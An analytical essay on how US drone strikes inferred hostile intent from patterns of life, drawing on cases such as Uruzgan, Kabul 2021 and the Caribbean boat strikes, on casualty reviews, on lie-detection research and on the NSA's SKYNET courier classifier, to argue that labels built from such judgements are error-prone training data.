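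The strike led to a change in procedure. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. put new restrictions on CIA drone strikes in Pakistan* (2011) reported that the State Department gained more influence over each attack and that the United States promised to warn Pakistan before striking particularly large groups. A congressional aide told the newspaper they didn't think much had changed.

The strike may have had another motive. It came the day after Pakistan released Raymond Davis, a CIA contractor who had killed two men in Lahore. Airwars notes that the US ambassador had tried to stop the attack and that an American official reportedly called it retaliation for Davis's imprisonment. If it was retaliation, the analysts' reading of the meeting mattered less than it seems, and Datta Khel is weaker evidence of how cues mislead people.

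### The hostages in the border compound, January 2015

In January 2015 the CIA struck a compound near the Afghanistan-Pakistan border. The strike killed an American member of al-Qaeda and two of the group's hostages, the American contractor Warren Weinstein and the Italian aid worker Giovanni Lo Porto. Intelligence officials had believed some al-Qaeda officials were in the building but didn't know which ones, according to HuffPost's *CIA Hostage-Killing Strike Underscores 'Close Enough' Nature Of Drone Targeting* (2015).

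President Obama announced the deaths on 23 April, about three months later. He said hundreds of hours of surveillance had led officials to believe this was an al-Qaeda compound with no civilians present.

The observers were right that al-Qaeda was present but wrong that no civilians were. Unlike the passengers in Uruzgan, Weinstein and Lo Porto did nothing that anyone misread. Their captors had good reason to hide them, so the observers probably never saw them. The observers took the lack of any sign of civilians as evidence that there were none.

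The strength of that evidence depends on how likely a civilian is to be seen. Suppose officials think there is a 10 per cent chance that a compound holds civilians, and long surveillance would reveal ordinary residents 95 per cent of the time. If they see none, the chance falls to about 0.6 per cent. But if the only civilians likely to be there are captives whom surveillance would reveal 5 per cent of the time, seeing none lowers the chance only to about 9.5 per cent. More hours of video can therefore help rule out ordinary residents while doing very little to rule out captives.

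This mistake came to light because two Western governments were looking for the men. If the two prisoners had been Pakistani, officials might well have counted three dead militants and investigated no further.

### Zemari Ahmadi's car, August 2021

On 26 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, the local branch of Islamic State attacked Kabul airport. Three days later, the US military was looking for a white Toyota Corolla that it believed was carrying explosives. A drone followed one for about eight hours, then fired a missile at it outside the driver's home. JURIST's *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors* (2021) reports that the strike killed ten civilians, three men and seven children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation.

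Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* lists the cues that the military misread. Ahmadi's car was at a compound that the military had wrongly connected with Islamic State. He received a laptop bag from his boss, which matched intelligence about how the airport attack was carried out. He filled large containers with water because the supply at his house was unreliable, and the analysts took them for explosives.

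None of this was strong evidence. Corollas are the most common cars in Afghanistan, and plenty of people carry laptops and water. A cue's value depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing it if the person is hostile divided by the chance if the person is harmless. Suppose one white Corolla in 1,000 carries a bomb, and a bomber is three times as likely as another driver to collect a laptop bag and three times as likely to load containers. If these cues are independent, seeing both raises the probability of a bomb from 0.1 to about 0.9 per cent.

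The analysts must have started from a much higher probability, probably because of the compound. Once they believed Islamic State was using it, an ordinary errand from there looked like preparation for an attack. The bag and the containers then seemed to confirm that belief, but the belief had shaped how the analysts saw them. If an analyst would interpret any container a suspect carried as a bomb, seeing a container has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and shouldn't add to the suspicion.

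Officials first claimed that the strike had killed at least one Islamic State facilitator and three civilians. General Mark Milley, the most senior US officer, called it a "righteous strike" (ABC13, *US military admits it killed 10 civilians, targeted wrong vehicle*, 2021). According to Gnych and Purkiss (2021), the New York Times, the Washington Post and CNN each investigated, and the military admitted its mistake on 17 September, 19 days after the strike.

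The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, presented his review in November. The Intercept (2021) reported that he blamed confirmation bias and communication failures, and found no violation of the laws of war. Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* reported that he also said evidence of a child was visible in the footage two minutes before the strike. Said asked people to judge the decision by what was known at the time, when troops were expecting another bomb. This is a reasonable point about blame, but it doesn't make a label produced under that pressure more accurate.

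Said didn't disclose the intelligence that first drew attention to Ahmadi, so outsiders can't tell how much the decision rested on his behaviour. In January 2023 the military gave the New York Times 66 partly redacted pages of an earlier investigation after the newspaper sued for them, according to JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023).

The US military made a different kind of mistake on 3 May 2023, when a drone strike in north-west Syria killed Lotfi Hassan Misto, a 56-year-old farmer. The military announced that it had killed a senior al-Qaeda leader, but within weeks officials were no longer confident that they had hit their target, as Just Security's *Death by Drones* describes. One official still maintained that Misto belonged to al-Qaeda, although a rival group controlled the area. About a year after the strike, US Central Command concluded that it had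 mistaken a civilian for its target.

### Boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific since September 2025

The campaign against alleged drug boats began on 2 September 2025 with an attack that killed 11 people in the Caribbean. By August 2026 it had killed at least 221, according to Blackburn's count for CNN, and the strike on 30 November that Ceder reported killed six more. No other campaign described here has produced so many judgements about intent in so short a time, and outsiders know less about the basis for them than about the Uruzgan convoy.

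The military needs "reasonable certainty" that the adult males aboard are members or affiliates of a listed drug organisation. Age and sex are roughly visible from the air, but the military must infer affiliation using three secret criteria. Two senators say these include neither drugs nor weapons. US Southern Command typically mentions intelligence in its announcements and says the boat was on a known trafficking route. A route is weak evidence if fishermen and migrants use the same waters, and nobody outside the government can tell how much weight the military gives it.

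The family of Alejandro Carranza, a Colombian killed in a strike in September 2025, says he was out fishing, and has complained to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights. In January 2026, relatives of Chad Joseph and Rishi Samaroo, two Trinidadians, sued the US government over the October 2025 strike that killed them. The relatives say the men were on their way home from Venezuela, where they had been fishing and working on farms.

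Other relatives don't deny the smuggling. In interviews the Associated Press published in November 2025, people in villages on Venezuela's north-eastern coast said that some of the dead had been carrying drugs. But they described most of them as poor men, including a fisherman and a bus driver, who earned perhaps $500 a trip, and not as terrorists or cartel leaders.

The Trump administration says that the United States is in an armed conflict with drug cartels, which it has designated as terrorist organisations, and that the crews are therefore lawful targets. It also says intelligence confirms the purpose of each voyage. It has published short videos of many strikes but has generally not named the dead or shown evidence of what they were carrying.

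Nobody has publicly proved whether most of those killed were smuggling. Families have reasons to protect their dead relatives' reputations, and much of the physical evidence sank. The government could have tested its claims against the two survivors of an October 2025 strike, but it sent them home.

The accounts from Venezuela also leave unclear what "affiliated" means, which better evidence wouldn't settle. Suppose a bus driver takes one load of cocaine to Trinidad for a gang he has never otherwise dealt with. Representative Jacobs was told that the word could cover someone three steps removed from a member, but whether it covers the driver depends on the definition. In the earlier notation, Y has no settled value for him. A developer who trained a model on these verdicts would have to decide what counted as a mistake before measuring how often the military had made one.

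Even a clear video may not settle what people intend. Two men survived the first missile on 2 September 2025 and were clinging to the wreck when a later one killed them. After members of Congress watched the footage that December, Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, said he saw men trying to right a boat loaded with drugs so they could carry on. Representative Jim Himes, a Democrat, said he saw two people in distress with no means of getting away. A model trained on Cotton's labels would learn something different from one trained on Himes's.

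### Which cues recur

Only some of these were signature strikes in the strict sense. Datta Khel was almost certainly one, and the attack on the border compound fits the definition because officials didn't know who was inside. The boat strikes also appear to fit, unless the secret criteria include specific intelligence about each crew. In Uruzgan and Kabul, observers inferred hostility from the behaviour of people they couldn't identify, but the military justified those strikes as defence against an imminent attack. Misto was killed because the military mistook him for a particular man it was targeting, so the table shows the reported cues in only the other five cases.

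| Cue | Uruzgan | Datta Khel | Border compound | Kabul | Boats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link to a suspect place or person | Near a village where Taliban were gathering | Taliban at the meeting | Building used by al-Qaeda | Compound wrongly tied to Islamic State | Known trafficking route |
| Men in a group | 21 "military-age males" | About 40 men | Not reported | Not reported | Adult males aboard |
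| Weapons | Three rifles reported, none found | "Heavily armed men" | Not reported | None reported | Not among the criteria |
| Unidentified objects | Bundles in clothing, a warm spot in a truck | Not reported | Not reported | Laptop bag, water containers | Not disclosed |
| Type of vehicle | Having vehicles in a poor area | Not reported | Not reported | White Corolla | Not disclosed |
| No civilians recognised | Children reclassified | Not reported | Hostages unseen | Child unnoticed | Not disclosed |

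A link to a suspect place or person appears in all five columns. Such a link is often reasonable evidence, and at the border compound the inference from it was correct. It fails where fighters and civilians share the same roads, meetings and waters, which is where the military most needs to tell them apart.

Groups of men appear in three columns, but their sex and age can't have been strong evidence that they were fighters. If every fighter is an adult man and so is a quarter of everyone else, being an adult man multiplies the odds that someone is a fighter by four. In the imaginary district with 500 fighters among 100,000 people, that raises the probability from 0.5 per cent to about 2 per cent.

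Observers also failed to recognise civilians in three cases, but for different reasons. The Uruzgan crew discounted signs of children, the Kabul team overlooked a child, and nobody could see the hostages. Only the first is clearly a habit of interpretation that a model could learn from the labels.

The recurrence is evidence of systematic error, and so is a much larger collection of records. In *“Mistakes” in War*, Hathaway and Khan (2024) examined the US military's own assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties. They conclude that some errors are the predictable result of a system that does little to learn from them. The recurring errors include misidentified targets and undetected civilians.

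The cases investigators find are not a random sample of strikes. Investigators look for strikes that killed civilians, and they are more likely to succeed when someone survives, relatives can reach a journalist, or the victim worked for a foreign organisation. Uruzgan is so well documented partly because, as Holder points out, it happened on a conventional battlefield and was not a targeted killing. The documented cases may make mistakes look more common than they are, but similar mistakes elsewhere remain on record as successful strikes.

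The selection also means that the table can suggest how often a cue is present when overseers are wrong, P(cue | mistake), but not how often they are wrong when the cue is present, P(mistake | cue), which is what a developer needs to know. If nearly every strike involves a link to a suspect place, nearly every mistaken strike will too, whether or not the link misleads anyone. The Associated Press investigation that covered Datta Khel looked at ten strikes and found that six had killed only militants. Those six had hit vehicles, compounds or both, so the cues that preceded mistakes elsewhere may have been accurate in those cases.

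A model trained on the original verdicts could not separate the two groups, because the convoy and the meeting would carry the same "hostile" label as the compounds full of fighters. The model would learn to assign a high probability of hostility to men near a suspect place, including those at the next tribal council. It might do better if the archive also included many harmless gatherings that analysts had watched and correctly left alone, but a collection of strikes contains none.

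The model would also lose evidence that ought to clear people. If overseers mark convoys as hostile both when they approach and when they leave, then

P(L = 1 | approaching) = P(L = 1 | leaving),

and training gives the direction of travel no weight. The same happens with rifles if overseers treat their absence as concealment. A model of the Uruzgan crew would make the crew's mistake without needing any of its fear or impatience, because the labels alone would teach it that nothing the passengers did made a difference.

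The detail in each record matters as much as the number of cases in the archive. The commander's order to fire would give the convoy a single label of 1. If the archive also kept the analysts' message that the vehicles were leaving and the lawyer's view that he saw no hostile intent, a model could at least learn that the people who judged this pattern disagreed about it. It still wouldn't learn that the passengers were Hazaras looking for work unless someone changed the label.

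## How reliable it is to infer intent from patterns of life

Investigations like those into Uruzgan and Kabul start from strikes that went wrong, so they can't show how often analysts infer intent correctly. American officials have long said that analysts usually do, because they can watch people by drone for days before anyone has to decide whether to strike.

### The officials' case

In a speech in April 2012, reproduced by The American Presidency Project, President Obama's counterterrorism adviser, John Brennan, argued that new technology let the government stay close to its targets for longer and so better understand what was happening on the ground. He said that officials could call off an attack if civilians were at risk and come back another day, and that they had done so. He described civilian deaths as "exceedingly rare".

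Waiting can help. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, by CNA, a research organisation that works for the US military, describes a helicopter crew who saw two people digging in a road and suspected they were burying a bomb. Nobody was in immediate danger, so the crew moved to get a better view and saw that the two were children.

But Brennan was defending strikes on specific members of al-Qaeda. Mother Jones' *What Obama's Counterterrorism Chief Won't Say About Drone Strikes* (2012) pointed out that he left out signature strikes. A week of video may well establish whether a known man lives in a house, but it is harder to establish from the same video that an unknown man is a fighter.

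The White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (May 2013) set out the administration's standards for use outside areas of active hostilities. They require "near certainty" that a lawful target is present and that no non-combatant will be hurt. An agency that wants to attack anyone other than an identified leader must describe the types of target and its internal process for approving each attack. It must also use all reasonably available means to find out who the target is. The White House left the agencies to work out procedures for assessing near certainty.

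Officials later published figures to support their claims. The government estimated that strikes outside Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan killed between 2,372 and 2,581 combatants over seven years, according to DW's *US drone policy disclosed*, and up to 116 civilians, according to Global News' *US releases conditions for lethal drone strikes*. Even with the highest civilian figure and the lowest combatant figure, civilians were less than 5 per cent of the dead.

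That would imply very good precision if someone had independently checked who the dead were, but the government itself decided whom to count as a combatant. If a tenth of the 2,372 were in fact civilians, the civilian share would be about 14 per cent. The White House has denied that it counts every man of military age near a target as a combatant, but it has not published the evidence it used to classify each person. The totals also combine strikes on named people with signature strikes, so there is no separate figure for judgements based on behaviour.

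### Operation Haymaker

Operation Haymaker was a campaign of raids and air strikes against al-Qaeda and the Taliban in north-eastern Afghanistan. The Intercept's *Manhunting in the Hindu Kush* published leaked slides about it in 2015, including the military's results for five months of 2012.

| | Raids | Air strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Missions | 27 | 27 |
| Intended targets captured or killed | 13 | 19 |
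| People captured | 61 | Not given |
| People killed | 2 | 155 |
| Success rate, as the military measured it | 48% | 70% |

The military measured success by dividing the number of intended targets by the number of missions, so a strike that killed its target counted as a success no matter how many other people it killed. Only about 12 per cent of the people killed in air strikes were intended targets (19, against 155 killed; it is unclear whether the 155 includes the 19, but the share is similar either way). Over 14 months, air strikes killed 219 people, of whom about 35 were intended targets.

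The rest were not necessarily civilians. Jurecic (2015), in *What The Intercept Found in “The Drone Papers”*, objected that an unidentified person can still be a combatant. If a missile hits a commander's convoy, the men riding with him are probably fighters too, even if nobody knows their names.

Jurecic is right about the logic, so the share of fighters among the dead could be anywhere from about 12 to 100 per cent. The military's labels don't narrow the range much. The person who leaked the slides told The Intercept that the military recorded dead men as "enemy killed in action" unless evidence showed otherwise. Jurecic's argument relies on the company people keep, which is often good evidence but apparently misled the analysts at Datta Khel.

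The raids could have provided a better test, because soldiers can question the people they capture. Of the 61 people captured, 48 were not the intended targets. The military may have found out how many of those 48 were fighters, but the published results don't include that number.

On a request to strike Qari Munib, an alleged Taliban subcommander, the military marked its confidence as between nine and ten out of ten. A drone then killed a man whom analysts had linked to Munib's communications. Five days later, NATO announced that Afghan and coalition forces had killed Munib the previous day. Either NATO misdescribed the drone strike or the drone had killed someone else. Matching a few hundred such forms with what investigators later established would show whether analysts who say nine out of ten are right about 90% of the time.

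Each Haymaker mission began with a named person, so the slides don't measure the accuracy of signature strikes. At most, they are evidence of how the military labelled the people around a target. US special operations command in Afghanistan declined to discuss the campaign because it remained classified.

### Phone data in Yemen and Somalia

The other leaked study, by a Pentagon surveillance task force, covered strikes in Yemen and Somalia from January 2011 to summer 2012. The Intercept's *Firing Blind* describes how far surveillance there fell short of the days of continuous watching that officials had in mind.

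Most targets in Yemen were about 500 kilometres from the main American air base in Djibouti, and some in Somalia were more than 1,000 kilometres away. Aircraft could spend half their flight time travelling to and from targets. Before a strike, commanders gathered several aircraft over one target, which left other targets unwatched. The task force called these gaps in surveillance "blinks".

A gap in the video matters more for some inferences than others. If analysts already know a man's face, they can find him again when the aircraft returns. But if their case against him depends on where he went and whom he met, the missing hours may contain a harmless explanation for what they saw.

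Intercepted communications made up more than half the intelligence used to develop targets, and much of it came from foreign governments. The task force considered this material inferior to what soldiers get from prisoners and captured documents. It was also scarce in Somalia and Yemen, where the military received 160 and 50 reports of mobile phone data a month, compared with about 8,900 in Afghanistan.

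Analysts typically located a phone first and then studied video for physical features that would give them "near certainty" about the person. Michael Flynn, a former head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told The Intercept that intercepting a phone doesn't show that its owner is there. The pattern of a phone's calls also doesn't show why its owner made them. Three-quarters of operations in the region were strikes, which usually left no people to question or papers to read, so the analysts had few chances to learn whether they had been right.

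The task force did not calculate how often strikes killed the wrong people. It wrote the study while the military was arguing for more drones and better equipment, so it had a reason to emphasise shortages. A Pentagon spokesperson declined to comment on classified reports.

Jurecic found some support for the officials in the same documents. Crews in Yemen and Somalia had often held fire because they could not identify the target or lost sight of him. Approval for a target took 79 days on average, or 58 without one unusually slow case. The military did wait and call off attacks, as Brennan had said, but the documents don't show how accurate its judgements were when it attacked.

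### Larry Lewis's review of civilian casualties

Larry Lewis, a researcher at CNA, has studied American military mistakes for longer than almost anyone outside the chain of command. He and his colleagues reconstructed incidents from military investigations, weapon and sensor data, and press reports. By the time of CNA's report on AI, they had examined about 2,000 cases in which military operations harmed civilians, in countries including Iraq, Afghanistan, Syria, Somalia and Yemen.

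They distinguished two main causes. In collateral damage, forces attack a real enemy and also hurt civilians nearby. In misidentification, forces attack civilians they believe to be the enemy. American commanders in Afghanistan had assumed that collateral damage was the problem and designed their precautions accordingly, but about half the incidents were misidentifications.

Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis' *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), which Lewis wrote for the Joint Staff, goes further and calls misidentification the primary cause of civilian casualties in Afghanistan. Troops often fired in self-defence at people whose behaviour seemed threatening, such as a driver who ignored a warning or men digging beside a military road. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021), which Lewis co-wrote, attributes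 the vast majority of more than 2,000 incidents to human error. Sometimes people attached sound intelligence to the wrong person or place, and sometimes they read hostile intent into innocent behaviour. CNA (2024) lists "cognitive bias and false assumptions" among four general types of failure.

In the first half of 2005, American troops at checkpoints and in convoys in Iraq killed or injured more than 500 civilians who had seemed threatening. Soldiers thought a car that kept coming was attacking, but in dust and poor light the driver had often not noticed them waving. Some soldiers warned drivers with a green laser, which drivers took as a signal to go.

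Soldiers at a checkpoint can test their interpretation. One soldier fired a warning flare at an approaching car, noticed that the weather was hazy, and fired a second flare instead of shooting. The driver stopped. Warnings produce new evidence because harmless drivers who see them usually stop. When commanders in Afghanistan banned warning shots after a few had hurt people, harm to civilians increased overall. Analysts watching secretly from a drone can't test their interpretation this way, because people who don't know they are suspected can't do anything to show that the suspicion is wrong.

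Lewis's review is the best evidence that misidentification is common among cases of civilian harm, but it doesn't give the error rate for judgements of intent. Suppose misidentification causes 10 of the 20 strikes that harm civilians. That is half the incidents however many strikes the military carried out, but the error rate would be 10 per cent if it carried out 100 strikes and 1 per cent if it carried out 1,000. CNA also tracked the share of all strikes that harmed civilians, which is more useful, but that figure includes strikes that harmed bystanders as well as those that hit people who were misidentified.

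Lewis told The Intercept that in the period he studied in Afghanistan, drone strikes were ten times as likely to kill civilians as strikes by conventional aircraft. He blamed the drone camera's narrow view, which he compared to looking through a straw, and the fact that the people involved were spread across the world. His finding counts against Brennan's claim that a remote pilot may see more clearly. But the underlying study is classified, so outsiders can't check whether drones and conventional aircraft were flying similar missions.

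Lewis still recommends pattern-of-life analysis in the 2013 paper, along with better optics and more patience, to identify people more accurately. He also suggests that local forces may be better at telling hostile behaviour from local custom, and notes that operations with Afghan partners tended to cause fewer civilian casualties. These are reasonable conclusions from cases in which haste or ignorance did harm, but they don't show how accurate a patient analyst would be.

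### The Pentagon's casualty files

Azmat Khan, a reporter for the *New York Times*, sued the Pentagon to obtain its assessments of reported civilian casualties from air strikes in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. The newspaper published most of them in December 2021. Hathaway and Khan later examined these files, about 1,300 in all. The military had rated just over 200 of the reports "credible", meaning it thought civilian casualties were more likely than not.

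Khan also visited the sites of about 60 credible incidents and three dozen that the military had rejected or not yet assessed. Hathaway and Khan describe how the newspaper's findings at the sites differed from the Pentagon's records.

| Finding | Pentagon's credible cases | Sites the *Times* visited |
|---|---|---|
| Misidentification played a part | 4% | 17% |
| Failure to detect civilians played a part | About 20% | 37% |
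| Children among the casualties | 27% | 62% |

The military's files therefore seem to understate how often it misread people. How much they understate it is uncertain, because Khan did not choose the sites at random and could not always find the exact spot and witnesses. As in Lewis's review, all the percentages are shares of incidents in which someone had reported civilian harm, so they can't be converted into an error rate for strikes.

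Even 17 per cent is well below the half that Lewis found in Afghanistan, perhaps partly because the wars were different. Many of the Afghan mistakes involved people whom troops could see, while many strikes in Iraq and Syria hit buildings. Lewis told PBS's *Systemic shortfalls obscure true civilian cost of U.S. airstrikes against ISIS* that in such a strike the military doesn't know beforehand who is inside and can't see the effect on them afterwards. If a strike hits a building with a family inside whom nobody has seen, it counts as a failure to detect civilians, even if analysts also misread the men at the gate.

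Some of the files also record very little watching. Before attacking two supposed Islamic State headquarters in Tabqa in March 2017, the military relied on old reports, one from almost six months earlier. Reviewers found only about a minute of video from before and after the first strike, and less than two minutes for the second. They concluded that ten civilians had died. Cases like this show that officials did not always follow the practice they described, but not what longer watching would have achieved.

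In another case, analysts decided that two family homes in Mosul were an Islamic State command centre. They had seen up to seven men outside, some of whom opened and closed a gate for cars. The analysts saw no weapons, but did not count their absence as evidence against the theory because Islamic State fighters often hid theirs. The Uruzgan crew had reasoned about missing rifles in much the same way. Reviewers thought that more video might have shown women and ordinary domestic life, which supports the officials' belief in watching for longer.

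Checks after a strike can also go wrong. Near Raqqa, a task force looking for an explosives factory saw white bags in a walled compound and took them for bomb ingredients. It hit a truck that had left the compound and saw what looked like a second explosion, which seemed to confirm the theory, and it then received approval to bomb three buildings. Reviewers later found that the apparent second explosion was the first blast reflecting off a nearby building, and that the suspected factory was probably a cotton gin. In all the records, Hathaway and Khan found only one incident for which American investigators had visited the site.

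PBS's *How negligence, systemic issues lead to civilian casualties from U.S. airstrikes* quotes the generals heading Central Command and Special Operations Command as saying that the military had gone to "elaborate lengths" to protect civilians and that no systemic issues were causing the casualties. Lewis replied that he had seen the same patterns repeatedly in thousands of strikes. His answer is more convincing, because planners can take care over each strike and still share a habit of misreading what people do.

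### Judgements that researchers can check

Outside war, researchers can sometimes find out whether a judgement about intent was correct. The most evidence comes from studies of lie detection, because an experimenter can tell some people to lie and others to tell the truth.

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 papers and reports with 24,483 judges. People with no special aids or training were right 54 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. They correctly identified 47 per cent of lies, but they also judged 39 per cent of true statements to be lies. A speaker who was lying was therefore only about 1.2 times as likely to be judged a liar as one who was telling the truth. People did worse when they could see the speaker but not hear the words, which is how drone analysts usually observe people.

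In *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (2011), Hartwig and Bond used the lens model described earlier to study why people judge lies inaccurately. They found that people mostly rely on the right cues, but those cues are only weakly related to lying. In lens-model terms, G is high and Re is low, so even a perfectly consistent model of such judges would be inaccurate.

The 54 per cent figure doesn't apply to drone analysts. Most of these judges watched a stranger talk for a short time, often about something trivial, and about half the statements were lies. Analysts may watch for days, and they look at movements and contacts instead of facial expressions. But the studies do show that people can feel they are reading intentions when the behaviour they see contains very little information about intent.

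Airport screening is closer to the analysts' task, because officers look for a few dangerous people among many harmless ones. The US Transportation Security Administration trained officers to watch passengers for signs of stress, fear and deception. In a 2013 review, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, cited four analyses covering more than 400 studies. These analyses had found that people detect deception from behaviour no better than chance, or only slightly better.

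In a more favourable government study from 2011, officers using the behavioural signs found more "high-risk" passengers than random selection did. The GAO considered this inconclusive, partly because the officers knew which passengers the researchers had selected at random and might have treated them differently. "High-risk" also meant things like carrying forged documents or banned items, because terrorists were far too rare to count. The Department of Homeland Security disagreed with the GAO, arguing that research on lying was a poor guide to finding dangerous travellers.

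The agency then shortened its list of signs to 36 and cited 178 sources in support. The GAO reported in 2017 that 175 of the sources contained no valid evidence for the signs and that 28 of the 36 signs had no valid support. Those 28 may still work, since nobody had tested them properly, but the case shows that a security agency can train thousands of people to use cues without knowing whether they work. An officer in an airport queue sees each passenger only briefly, so the reviews are weaker evidence about surveillance over several days.

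The most encouraging evidence comes from a study of security camera footage. In *What Happens Next?*, Troscianko, Holmes and colleagues (2004) showed 100 clips from British streets to 50 professional camera operators and 50 people with no experience. Eighteen clips stopped just before a fight or an act of vandalism, another 18 looked similar but led to nothing, and the other 64 showed ordinary scenes. Both groups could tell the clips that led to trouble from the others, including the lookalikes, and did so about equally well. They relied especially on gestures and posture.

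So people can sometimes see what others are about to do. But the viewers in this experiment watched familiar behaviour from nearby, seconds before an act that had already begun to show in people's bodies. Drone analysts watch an unfamiliar society from far above, and they are more often asked to decide what kind of person someone is, such as a member of an armed group, which posture doesn't show.

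The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, considered the wider problem in *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008). Its committee concluded that automatically identifying terrorists by data mining was "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal". The members disagreed on whether any behavioural surveillance technique was ready for use against terrorism, and thought such methods might at most help to choose people for further investigation. The report is an expert review, not an experiment, but it concerns the same kind of inference. It also distinguished choosing someone for a closer look from treating a first impression as conclusive. A strike on an unknown person leaves little room for that closer look.

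### Why good cues fail when fighters are rare

Much of the difficulty comes from the base rate. Müller (2009) explains in *Would You Mind Being Watched by Machines?* that a search for very rare and very dangerous people has to avoid missing them, so it also catches many innocent people. He writes that a list of 200,000 suspected terrorists would be useless because nearly everyone on it would be innocent.

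How far a cue can be trusted depends on the odds before anyone sees it, because its likelihood ratio only multiplies them:

odds after seeing the cue = odds before × likelihood ratio

The table applies the formula to a very good cue, one that is 100 times as common among fighters as among other people. It also gives the likelihood ratio needed for 95 per cent of the people marked as fighters to be fighters, which is one possible reading of "near certainty".

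| Fighters among the people watched | Precision with a likelihood ratio of 100 | Likelihood ratio needed for 95% precision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 19 |
| 10% | 92% | 171 |
| 1% | 50% | 1,881 |
| 0.1% | 9% | 18,981 |

If 1 per cent of the people in a district are fighters, a cue shown by every fighter and by only 1 per cent of harmless people is wrong about half the people it marks. For 95 per cent of the marked people to be fighters, the cue could appear in only about one harmless person in 1,900. Carrying a rifle or visiting a suspect building is far more common than that among harmless people in a place where guards carry rifles and neighbours visit each other.

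One good defence of these inferences is that analysts don't watch people at random. If an informer has said that the men in a certain house are fighters, the base rate among those men may be 50 per cent, and a likelihood ratio of 19 is then enough to raise the probability to 95 per cent. But much of that accuracy comes from the informer. A model trained on an archive that leaves out the tip will be far too confident about men who behave the same way but whom no informer has mentioned.

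The other answer, that a long watch supplies many cues, is weaker when those cues come from the same routine. Suppose a visit to a suspect compound triples the odds that a man is a fighter. If each visit were independent evidence, ten daily visits would multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, enough to overcome almost any base rate. But if he goes there every day to buy fuel, all ten visits reflect one habit and together may do little more than triple the odds.

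Longer observation therefore helps most when it could reveal something that distinguishes between the competing explanations, such as the man filling a can at the pump or unloading mortar shells. Watching him make the same journey for another week would not help to distinguish between them, although it might well make the analysts more confident.

### The missing test of analysts

Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of pattern-of-life analysts. Armed forces may have run such tests in secret, but no official claim of accuracy cites one.

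A test would not be especially hard to design. Armies already use role players in training exercises, and some could live as fighters for a week while many more lived as farmers, guards and traders. Analysts who didn't know the roles would watch from a drone, judge whether each person was a fighter and say how sure they were. The experimenters could then count the fighters the analysts missed and the harmless people they marked as hostile. They could also stop the video after an hour, a day and a week to see whether longer watching improved accuracy or only confidence.

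Role players in such a test behave as the exercise's designers think fighters behave, so analysts who shared the designers' assumptions would score too well. Raids offer more realistic material, because analysts often watch people before soldiers capture them, and the military can later learn who some of them were from interrogations and captured documents. If it kept the video and the analysts' original verdicts for people like the 48 unintended captives of Haymaker, it could compare those verdicts with what it learned afterwards. The sample would need to include people the military released and some it watched but left alone. Otherwise, it would again contain only people who had looked suspicious.

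## Targeting systems trained on such judgements

Armed forces and intelligence agencies have trained classifiers on analysts' beliefs without publishing any such test. Leaked slides, anonymous officers and one journalist's book have made parts of three systems public. The US National Security Agency (NSA) used one to search Pakistani phone records for couriers, the Israeli army used another to rate the residents of Gaza, and the Pentagon used the third, Project Maven, to look for people and vehicles in drone video.

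### SKYNET and the seven couriers

Al-Qaeda's leaders distrusted phones and sent messages by courier. The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications, had records for about 55 million phones in Pakistan and knew of seven that belonged to the leaders' couriers. As part of a programme called SKYNET, it tested whether a computer could pick out other phones that were used in the same way. NSA slides from around 2012 describe the experiment.

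The Intercept later published another set of slides, the NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), which lists the programme's cues. They include regular trips between particular cities, accepting only incoming calls, swapping handsets or SIM cards, and often switching the phone off. A trader who travels every week and saves money by letting other people call him would show some of these cues.

The NSA trained a classifier on six of the seven couriers, tested whether it could find the seventh, and repeated this with each courier left out in turn. For comparison, it used 100,000 random Pakistani phones and assumed that none belonged to a courier. That was reasonable, because even if couriers owned 1,000 of the 55 million phones, a random 100,000 would include only about two of theirs.

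The simplest detector averaged the known couriers' behaviour and looked for phones close to that average. The NSA then tried a random forest, an algorithm that builds many decision trees (sequences of yes-or-no questions) from random parts of the data and combines their answers. Finally, to find more training examples for the forest, it searched analysts' reports for the word "courier", collected the mobile numbers in them and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns.

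The table gives the share of non-couriers' phones that each detector flagged when its cut-off was low enough to catch half the couriers. The last two columns show what that rate would mean across all 55 million phones if 1,000 belonged to couriers.

| Detector | False alarm rate | Harmless phones flagged | Flagged phones that belong to couriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of known couriers | 20% | 11 million | 0.005% |
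| Random forest | 0.18% | 99,000 | 0.5% |
| Random forest with numbers from reports | 0.008% | 4,400 | 10% |

Popular Science also arrived at 99,000. The best detector did far better, and on these numbers it was 6,250 times as likely to flag a courier's phone as a non-courier's. But couriers are so rare that nine in ten of the phones it flagged would still belong to people who weren't couriers.

The rates are unreliable because they rest on so few cases. A rate of 0.008 per cent among 100,000 phones is eight phones. With seven couriers, "half" depends on the score of the middle one, so a single unusual courier could have made the rate many times higher or lower. Patrick Ball, a data scientist who has testified before war crimes tribunals, called the NSA's methods "ridiculously optimistic", according to the Benton Institute's *The NSA’s SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people*.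 He told SC Magazine that the algorithm was good but the training data was insufficient and unrepresentative.

The phone numbers from the reports were also a different kind of label from the original seven, because a number in a report about a courier might belong to someone he called. The NSA kept only phones with interesting travel, which removed any couriers who rarely travelled, so the forest would overestimate how sharply travel separates couriers from other people.

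When the NSA scored all 55 million phones, six of the top 100 were already "tasked", meaning that analysts had chosen to monitor them. A random sample of 100 would have contained 0.13 on average. The NSA considered this result "hopefully indicative" of good performance in the real world, but it is better evidence that the random forest's scores matched the analysts' choices. The other 94 phones could have belonged to undiscovered couriers or to travelling salesmen, and this measure would count either as a miss.

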